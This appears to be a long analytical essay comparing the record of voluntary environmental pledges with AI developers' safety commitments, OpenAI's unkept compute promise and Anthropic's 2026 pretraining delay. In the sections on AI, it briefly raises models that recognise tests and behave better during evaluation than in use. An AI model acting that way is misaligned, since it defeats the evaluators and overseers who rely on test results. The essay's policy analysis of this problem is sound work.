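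King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Firms with dirtier plants by this measure were more likely to be members in 1990, which is adverse selection. Large firms and firms whose names business students recognised were also more likely to be members.

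Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times. But this stricter method relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox therefore concluded with some confidence that the programme hadn't made members improve faster, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

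The firm-level figures suggest that the association's programme did not work, even though the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly improvement of non-members rose by about 11 percentage points, while that of members rose by less than 2. In the plant-level figures, members did speed up, but only about half as much as non-members.

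King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the pledge also changed non-members' conduct, which makes them a poor comparison group. The study would then understate how much the programme improved the industry as a whole, though members would still deserve little of the credit.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more years of data, and used instrumental variables to account for firms' reasons for joining. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, plants whose owners had joined released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners had not. Releases were falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so joining set a plant back three to four years.

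The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The working version, which covered fewer plants, found no reliable average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox's results are consistent with this.

King and Lenox argue that a pledge to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works like insurance. After a spill, a member can point to the programme as evidence that it was following accepted practice, so it has less to fear from critics and may put less effort into prevention. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found some evidence that chemical firms did gain this kind of protection. The harm that one firm's accident did to other firms rose after a major industry crisis and fell once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

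### Responsible Care and accidents

The same programme looks much better when researchers count accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, since it makes a firm more likely to join but shouldn't affect how often its plants have accidents. They estimated that joining prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

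With matching instead of instruments, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the instrument-based estimate. The instrument-based figures also show accidents involving production processes or breaches of the programme's codes falling by 5.75 per 100 plants, which is odd because it exceeds the fall in accidents of all kinds. The large estimates therefore deserve little trust, but both methods found a reduction. Even the smaller reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

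One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while a steady release of solvent mostly harms the neighbours. A company already has good reasons to prevent explosions and may only lack the know-how, which the codes and the association's workshops could supply. It has less reason to spend money on cutting solvent emissions.

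### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the association required each member to have an independent auditor certify its management system under Responsible Care, and to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Critics had long said that the programme failed because members assessed themselves, so the new requirement was a good test of that view.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members and non-members before and after the introduction of third-party certification. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of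 accidents.

The content of the audits probably explains much of this. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) point out in an earlier draft, the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was excellent.

By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to obey those rules too, so the pledge added much less to what the law already required.

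Despite these results, outside audits may sometimes work. The reformed programme copied its certification from the ISO 14001 standard, and the draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes two careful studies in which facilities certified under that standard cut pollution more than others. Those facilities had chosen to be audited, whereas Responsible Care members had to accept an audit or leave their trade association, so many of them may have done the minimum.

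### The dispute over 33/50

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme has a better reputation. In 1991 the agency began writing to chief executives to ask them to help reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The companies that joined, about 1,300 in all, accounted for more than 60% of the releases. No company had its own target, and none faced a penalty for refusing to join or dropping out. Members could expect certificates, a mention in the agency's reports and some technical information.

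Releases covered by the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program fell by about half, and the agency announced that it had reached its final goal a year early. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies and tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. It also reduced the companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. The short-run fall in returns makes it harder to dismiss the programme as publicity, because a company that had changed nothing would have had no new expenses.

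Other researchers soon found rival explanations, several of which Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, set out:

- An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Releases of these two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the other 15.
- The baseline was 1988, three years before the programme began. More than a quarter of the eventual reduction had happened by 1991, so companies could join and take credit for old work.
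- Congress had put the 17 chemicals on a list of air pollutants that would face strict standards from 2000, which gave some firms a reason to act early.
- Some firms may have recycled more of the chemicals without using less of them.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, repeated the analysis with companies from 19 industry groups. The programme's effect disappeared once they allowed for earlier cuts and the general trend. They concluded that releases would have fallen anyway.

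The debate then shifted from companies to individual plants. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 had joined. A study that treats all 5,832 as participants includes almost five plants that had not joined for every one that had, which can hide a real effect.

Bi and Khanna compared 12,463 plants and found that those that had joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program cut their chemical releases at an annual rate 35% higher than the others. If other plants were cutting 10% a year, for example, participants would have been cutting 13.5%. The effect extended to the 15 chemicals that the ozone treaty didn't cover, but it came from plants that joined in 1991. Later joiners did no better than plants that stayed out. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's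 voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found that participating plants reduced their releases faster, and that the effect looked weaker in company-level data.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used data on individual plants but disagreed. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. They compared the plants that made their own commitment with sister plants that did not, and found no effect.

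The two results can both be right. If a company joins and its chief executive tells every plant manager to cut releases, the sister plants improve as well, so comparing plants within the company would show no difference. Comparing them with outside plants would still show one, but it could also come from the kind of company that joins, which Vidovic and Khanna wanted to rule out.

The programme probably reduced releases, mostly among the companies that joined at the start, but by much less than the headline figure of 50%. In their review of earlier work, Bi and Khanna note that Innes and Sam found lower releases among participants during the programme and in the three years after it ended. Companies that had joined only for the certificate would have had little reason to keep their releases down after the programme ended.

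### Putting the programmes together

Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. As Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports, they counted only measurable changes, such as how much a firm polluted, how much it recycled or how long it was in breach of the law. On average, participants did no better than firms that stayed out, which Darnall and Sides blamed partly on shirking and partly on weak goals. A firm can meet every requirement of an easy programme and still do worse than an outsider with a harder target of its own.

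An average over nine studies can hide a good programme among several poor ones. Resources (2007), an environmental policy magazine, summarised case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. The effects ranged from zero to 28%, and the 33/50 programme did far better than the rest. Energy and climate programmes achieved less than 10%, typically about 5%. Companies already have a reason to save energy because they pay for it, so a pledge adds less.

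Stronger incentives made surprisingly little difference to how much each participant did, but they had more effect on how many firms took part. Denmark, for instance, refunded almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and a firm that failed to follow through had to repay the full refund. Analysts estimated savings of 2–8%. In the United Kingdom, firms that signed climate agreements accounted for nearly 44% of industrial emissions. If participants cut their emissions by 5%, a programme covering 44% of emissions reduces the total by 2.2%, while one covering 10% reduces it by 0.5%.

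### Promises under inspection

Inspections seem to matter more for whether a firm keeps its promise. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities went on to comply better with the law.

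Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, which suggests that pledges may not reform the worst firms.

The findings about inspections and threats can be reconciled, although both put pressure on firms. Routine inspection applies to firms whether or not they promise anything, and it makes a false promise risky, whereas a threat aimed at one firm can lead a manager to sign without any interest in the work. Regulators don't choose their targets at random, however, so the heavily inspected facilities may have differed from the others in ways the study could not account for. The results suggest that self-policing works better alongside ordinary enforcement than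 as a replacement for it.

### Climate targets that came due in 2020

Most of these studies rely on data that firms had to report by law. When a company sets its own target and also reports the result, it can stop mentioning the target. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020.

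| Outcome | Companies | Share | News coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 14 articles, 6 of them linked to the firms' own press releases |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% | Three companies |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% | None |

Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% had met their target. If every company without a known outcome had missed its target, the success rate would be 61%. The true rate is probably between the two, since companies have more reason to leave a failure unreported than a success.

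Finnair is one of the companies that stopped mentioning a climate target. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline announced in 2017 that it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, its financial statements left out that target and included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

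Companies that missed their targets seldom admitted it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88. Only 26 reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about it. After companies missed their targets, their share prices, trading volumes, environmental ratings, tone of press coverage and number of shareholder proposals did not change significantly. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news.

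A company could therefore gain credit by announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it. Even so, most companies reported success. Some may have chosen easy targets, and the pandemic probably helped others by reducing output in 2020. The study has no comparison group of companies without targets, so it can't show how much of the reduction would have happened anyway.

### Conditions that recur

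Andrew King, who carried out the Responsible Care study with Lenox, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have three things in common: pressure on members from campaign groups or a possible law, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can change the rules as the programme grows. Nuclear power fits this description fairly well. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, backed by a government regulator that could order a shutdown.

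The pollution studies support the view that outside pressure helps firms keep their promises. Firms kept them better where inspectors were active, and the link that Maxwell and colleagues found between conservation groups and toxic releases is consistent with this. The studies also suggest that a definite goal helps. The 33/50 programme set an amount and a date for cutting releases of 17 chemicals, while Responsible Care specified procedures and let firms choose their own targets. With so few programmes, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the goal from the effects of other differences between them.

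Public data alone aren't enough to make signatories behave better than other firms. Responsible Care members had to report their releases to the same register as non-members, and they did no better. But the fall in accidents happened without outside certification or expulsions, so firms sometimes improve without the conditions on King's list, at least when the improvement also protects them.

### From measured pollution to AI safety

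AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They were studying one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules. Data that companies volunteer are a poor substitute. Vidovic and Khanna cite evidence that firms reported their greenhouse gas reductions to the US government selectively, in ways that made them look good. Most published scores for AI companies also depend on what the companies disclose.

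There are also very few AI developers to compare, whereas Responsible Care had about 160 members among roughly 1,500 firms. Most leading AI developers have signed at least one major pledge, and a company that refuses one, as Meta did with the European code, differs from the others in too many ways for matching to isolate the effect of signing.

The worst harms are rare as well. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because one firm has too few of them to judge it by. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could study accidents only because they had nearly 3,000 plants and 14 years of records. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a pledge halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% with the pledge and 37% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the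 pledge had worked, and waiting for stronger evidence would mean risking a catastrophe.

Researchers can measure precautions more easily than harm. For example, they can check whether a developer tests each model before release or how quickly it fixes a known weakness. But the chemical industry's management systems were precautions too, and certifying them had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Test results are closer to the harm, although models that can detect a test may behave better during it than in use.

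The accident studies are probably a better guide to AI than the pollution studies, because accidents and AI catastrophes are both sudden, and firms may not know how to prevent them. If the self-interest explanation is right, pledges should help most where a failure would hurt the developer. One example is the theft of model weights, which are the company's most valuable asset. A smaller developer could also learn a lot from a larger one's security practices. Pledges should help less to stop a model from helping a stranger make a weapon, because, as with pollution, most of the damage falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

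## How a pledge becomes performative

When a pledge mostly protects strangers, its signer gets credit for signing but has little reason to do the work. This can happen even when a company's executives sign in good faith, if its engineers carry on as before because their budgets and deadlines haven't changed. Sociologists call this decoupling, a gap between a formal policy and daily practice, or between the practice and the goal it should serve.

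### Policy without practice, and practice without results

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and companies adopt the policies and departments that people expect of a respectable organisation because funders and regulators reward them for it. These policies often interfere with the work, so organisations keep policy and practice apart, which is called decoupling, and avoid inspecting themselves too closely. On this account, decoupling is a fairly rational response to an audience that can see the policy but not the practice.

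In February 2012, for example, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of advertising trade associations, pledged to honour "Do Not Track", a browser setting for people who don't want websites to track them across the web. Browser makers added the setting, and people switched it on. But advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups couldn't agree on what a website had to do in response, and the alliance left the talks in 2013. Most websites kept ignoring the setting, so users had a formal choice about tracking that had almost no effect.

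In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a gap between practice and goal, in which an organisation carries out its policy, with staff, forms and audits, but the activity has little connection with the result people wanted. An AI developer has this gap if it runs every test it promised on a model that can recognise tests. Inspection may not help, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem.

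Bromley and Powell thought the gap between what organisations do and what it is meant to achieve was becoming more common because organisations increasingly have to account for their actions. Evidence of activity is the easiest to supply. A reviewer who only asks whether a firm ran its tests can therefore get the firm to follow its policy, but leave it with a well-documented routine that doesn't protect anyone.

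### What a signature is worth

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, showed that a signal can be trusted only if it is harder for the wrong type of sender to send than for the right type. Keeping a pledge is harder for careless firms, but signing one is about equally easy for every firm, so outsiders can't infer from a signature alone that a firm is careful.

Suppose the credit for signing a pledge is worth 10 to a firm. Keeping the pledge costs a careful firm 2, because it already does most of what the pledge requires, and costs a careless firm 12. Either firm could instead sign and only pretend to comply, which costs 1 for a press release and a web page.

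| | Sign and keep the pledge | Sign and pretend | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Careless firm | −2 | 9 | 0 |

Without review, both firms sign, so outsiders can't use the signature to tell the careful firm from the other. Even the careful firm would gain 1 by pretending, so it stays honest only out of principle.

Now suppose someone checks. A careless firm that pretends can expect:

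10 − 1 − (chance of detection × penalty)

It stays out only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 9. At a 30% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 30, or three times the credit for signing. At a 10% chance, it must exceed 90. The penalty can include lost customers and embarrassment as well as fines, but it can be small, as it was for the companies that missed their 2020 climate targets.

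A much smaller penalty is enough for the careful firm, which prefers keeping the pledge to pretending once the expected penalty exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is 30%, that means a penalty of just over 3. When the penalty is between about 3 and 30, the careful firm keeps its pledge and the careless one pretends. Review with penalties in this range improves conduct, but customers still can't learn anything from the list of signers because both firms sign.

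Careful firms have an interest in stricter review because pretenders make the signature less valuable. If customers learn that half the signers are pretending, they might cut the credit they give from 10 to 5, reducing a careful firm's gain from 8 to 3. But a careful firm also has to trust the reviewer. With a penalty of 31 and a 5% chance that the reviewer wrongly finds a breach, its expected gain from signing falls by 1.55. If that chance rises above about 26%, the careful firm won't sign either.

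### Old work and late signatures

The easiest pledge for a firm to keep is a promise to do what it already does. Chemical companies took credit under the 33/50 programme for cuts they had made before it began, and IBM answered the Seoul commitment with a summary of its existing AI governance. Such a promise may still prevent a decline, but firms usually present the existing practice as an improvement, and readers who don't know that it predates the pledge will give them too much credit.

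Other firms sign late, when staying out has started to look bad. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho's *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010) examined this pattern among American electric utilities in Climate Challenge, a federal programme to cut greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2000. Utilities that joined at the start tended to take substantive action, while later ones tended to sign without doing much. The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. By the time the others joined, the programme had a reputation that they could share just by signing.

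The 33/50 results fit this pattern, since the effect Bi and Khanna found came from plants that joined in the first year. Still, a late signature is only weak evidence that a firm signed for show. A firm may join late because it is young, or because a pledge written for larger companies didn't apply to it before.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Some firms promise resources and don't supply them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This research needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips for products, so the promise looked like an expensive commitment to safety.

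OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never supplied the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received only 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

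The wording made the 20% promise easier to escape than it looked. One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never settled how it would allocate the 20%, and Quartz gives "20% each year for four years" and "5% a year for four years" as two possible readings. The difference is large because AI companies add computing power so fast. Suppose a company has 100 units when it makes the promise and 300 a year later. If it owes its safety team 20 units every year, the team's share of the new total is 6.7%. If it owes 20 units spread over four years, or 5 a year, the share is 1.7%, and the company could still argue that it had kept a promise of 20%.

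That reading may be too generous to OpenAI. The people who worked with the team evidently expected more, and leaders who thought they were on schedule would have had less reason to refuse so many requests. The accounts come mostly from unnamed sources, some of whom may have left on bad terms, and OpenAI could point to safety research elsewhere in the company. But it could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team used. Because outsiders couldn't see that figure, OpenAI got credit for the pledge in July 2023 and faced criticism only after people began to resign.

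### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when organisations adopt ethical principles, boards or research programmes mainly to look responsible. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", its environmental equivalent. Critics often also charge that organisations make these pledges to head off binding regulation.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped spread the term with a 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*. Metzinger belonged to a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. Only four were ethicists, by Metzinger's count, and many came from industry. Metzinger and a colleague drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines referred to "critical concerns"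 instead.

One objection to ethics guidelines is that general principles don't change what engineers do. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, such as whether to report a problem in a product. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American professional body for computing. These participants made much the same choices as the others. The experiment measured answers on a questionnaire, and reading a code once is different from working under it for years, but the result doesn't support the expectation that publishing principles will change a company's conduct.

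The charge of ethics washing is also easy to make, and hard for a sincere company to disprove. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned that critics who dismiss all ethics work in technology as a sham lose a useful way of questioning companies. The European Union's AI Act later prohibited certain kinds of social scoring, which had been one of Metzinger's red lines. The guidelines may have been weak, but participants in the debate over them had at least raised the idea.

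### Anthropic's delay: expensive for whom, useful to whom?

A signer can give up a lot to keep a pledge that does little for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which means getting it to act as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

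*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other measures that Anthropic announced at the same time. The table separates what Anthropic gives up under each measure from how it may benefit everyone else.

| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of its lead over competitors | Dangerous abilities arrive a few days later; thieves find the weights harder to steal, if the security work succeeds |
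| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Two weeks without its best research tool, for each such model | Major milestones arrive a few weeks later, if Anthropic keeps this up |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Sales | Less misuse, by an unknown amount |
| Move more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards | Their work on more capable models | Depends on what they achieve |

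Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to a footnote in the essay, reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after it listed on the stock market. One day's price change can't isolate the effect of one announcement, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be ruinous.

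The next day, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's 42-day pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is much smaller than the delay largely because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

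The 14-day wait sounds smaller but would have more effect, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that, if companies kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm either. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because a company can continue research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

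A count of days can't settle this dispute, although some critics think it does, because the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how others would respond to a pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable.

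Days of delay are also an incomplete measure of the benefit. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. If that work prevents a theft of the model's weights, the delay was worth far more than three days. It was worth little, even to people who wanted a slowdown, if the security team achieves nothing. Later evidence about the model's security would be a better test of the benefit than a forecast of when dangerous abilities arrive.

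The delay does not meet the definition of performative if Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, but nobody outside the company can be sure of that. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished training some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway, in which case the delay would change nothing. Another reader replied that staff would expose a fake delay. That seems plausible, since moving more than 100 people is hard to hide, but it relies on employees choosing to speak out rather than on any right of outsiders to inspect.

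Anthropic had set itself a higher standard in June 2026, when it said that a pause would need participation from the other leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The November delay involved only one company. Evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's could perhaps confirm the delay, but so far the public has only Amodei's word for it. The 14-day promise gives Anthropic more discretion, because the company describes it as an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

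### Can empty talk become binding?

Companies often describe themselves as more responsible than they are, which critics call hypocrisy. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended some of this talk, arguing that people sometimes have to state an ideal before they can work towards it. Once a company has said publicly that it puts safety first, employees can quote that statement in a budget meeting, and journalists can ask why the company has not acted on it. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, they would announce less, and there would be no promises to hold them to.

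There is some evidence that a pledge made partly for show can lead to real changes. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied banks that had signed the Equator Principles, a pledge to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects before financing them. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), they describe banks that joined partly for appearances and then found it hard to back out because campaigners kept judging them by their own words. Over time, some banks hired the staff and set up the procedures that the principles called for.

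Amodei's essays fit this pattern too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for a slowdown and came with a promise to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. By the end of November, the company had begun working with them and had announced the training delay. Critics who had read the essay would have noticed if nothing had followed. But the same worries could have produced both the essay and the delay, so the order of events doesn't show that publishing the essay had any effect.

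Amodei says hiring can also make words binding. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that rival companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety work whether or not it mattered to them, so the other company may draw the wrong conclusion. Job applicants here pose the same signalling problem as firms.

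OpenAI's case is less encouraging. Leike did hold the company to its words, publicly and with more authority than any outsider, but only as he was leaving, and the team ceased to exist. His criticism damaged OpenAI's reputation but didn't get the researchers their chips. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared governments' records of repression between 1976 and 1999 and found that signing human rights treaties often did nothing to improve a government's conduct, and sometimes went with worse conduct. Conduct tended to improve where citizens had stronger links to international campaign groups. Governments aren't companies, but the result suggests that making a pledge matters less than whether somebody has the means to hold the signatory to it.

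The studies of companies are mostly case studies, and researchers tend to pick cases in which something interesting happened. They would therefore miss corporate promises that everyone forgot, even if there were hundreds. Aspirational talk therefore deserves some patience when it is recent and the speaker still depends on people who will remember it, such as employees who could easily work elsewhere. After a few years without action, describing a pledge as aspirational is no longer a good defence.

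### Signs of substance

An outsider can usually look for several signs before any formal review. A determined firm could fake some of them, so they are stronger evidence together than alone.

- The firm can name something that it stopped, postponed or paid for because of the pledge, and the date is later than the signature.
- A promise of resources comes with a unit, a starting amount and a period, and the team that should receive them is free to say whether it did. OpenAI's 20% lacked a clear period.
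- The firm reports on the target it originally set, including when it misses, instead of replacing it with a new one.
- The firm decides in advance what will trigger the costly step. Commenting on an earlier slowdown, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".
- People outside the firm's control can see the evidence, and it concerns the harm itself as well as the firm's activity. For a promise to protect model weights, the result of an attempted break-in is better evidence than the number of staff who completed security training.
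- The people in charge of carrying out the pledge stay in their jobs, and have the authority to delay a product.

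## Who checks whether a pledge is kept

Looking for such signs takes hours, and most people affected by an AI model will never do it. They rely on someone else to check. Whether they can trust the verdict depends on who pays the reviewer and what the firm lets the reviewer see. Even an honest and well-informed reviewer may change nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judges accountability by whether somebody can observe the conduct, somebody can make the firm justify it, and somebody can impose consequences. The paper compares six arrangements, ranging from sentencing software to nuclear inspection, and considers the design of AI developers' voluntary commitments the weakest.

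The table lists six kinds of review, roughly from least to most independent. The order is rough because a reviewer inside the company sees far more than someone who scores its public documents, but needs the company's permission to be there.

| Review | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who reads the result | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | Everything | The public and officials | The company leaves out what went badly |
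| Report to a common template | The company, while a public body runs the website | Everything, though readers see only the answers | Officials, researchers and customers | Nobody verifies the answers |
| Outside scoring | Donors and universities | Published documents | Journalists, officials and the companies | Good documents score better than good conduct |
| Peer review | The industry, through membership fees | Whatever members open to each other | Mostly the member itself | Peers go easy on each other or keep bad results private |
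| Paid audit | The company | Whatever the contract covers | Managers, the board and sometimes the public | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Review with access to internal data | Donors, governments or the company | Non-public data and staff | The public, after redactions | The company controls access and can hide evidence |

### Six years of reports on disinformation

A company knows more about its own conduct than outsiders do, so a self-report can be very informative if the company is candid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models pose little catastrophic risk and has a section on the limits of that case. It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude might catch mistakes, but it is not an independent judge of its own trustworthiness.

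The European Union's code of practice on disinformation is probably the longest trial of self-reporting by technology companies. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising trade groups signed it in 2018. They promised to act against fake accounts, make political advertising more transparent, and publish an annual report on their work that a third party could review. Before the European elections of May 2019, Facebook, Google and Twitter also sent monthly reports to the European Commission.

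The Commission complained that the platforms' first reports gave too little information on results. Platforms tended to report activity, such as the number of accounts they had removed. But if a platform reports removing two million fake accounts, a reader can't tell whether that is nearly all of them or a small fraction, or whether users now see less disinformation.

Independent assessments reached much the same conclusion. In 2020 a group of European audiovisual regulators examined the reports and found the data too general to verify what the platforms had done, especially in individual countries. The Commission's own assessment that year found that platforms applied the code unevenly, lacked shared definitions, and had no agreed indicators of success. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had fallen short of holding platforms accountable.

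A new version of the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Platforms now had to fill in a common template every six months and give figures for each country, which made omissions easier to see. When the first reports came out in February 2023, the European Commission publicly criticised Twitter's for being short of data and containing nothing on the promises to support fact-checkers. Twitter left the code three months later.

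The template improved the reports but did not make them reliable. In *But Did They Really?* (2024), Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park reviewed the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and found that the companies only partly met the code's reporting requirements. In 2025 the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, evaluated reports on the first half of 2024. It judged the companies' efforts limited and inconsistent, and found little evidence of how well the measures worked.

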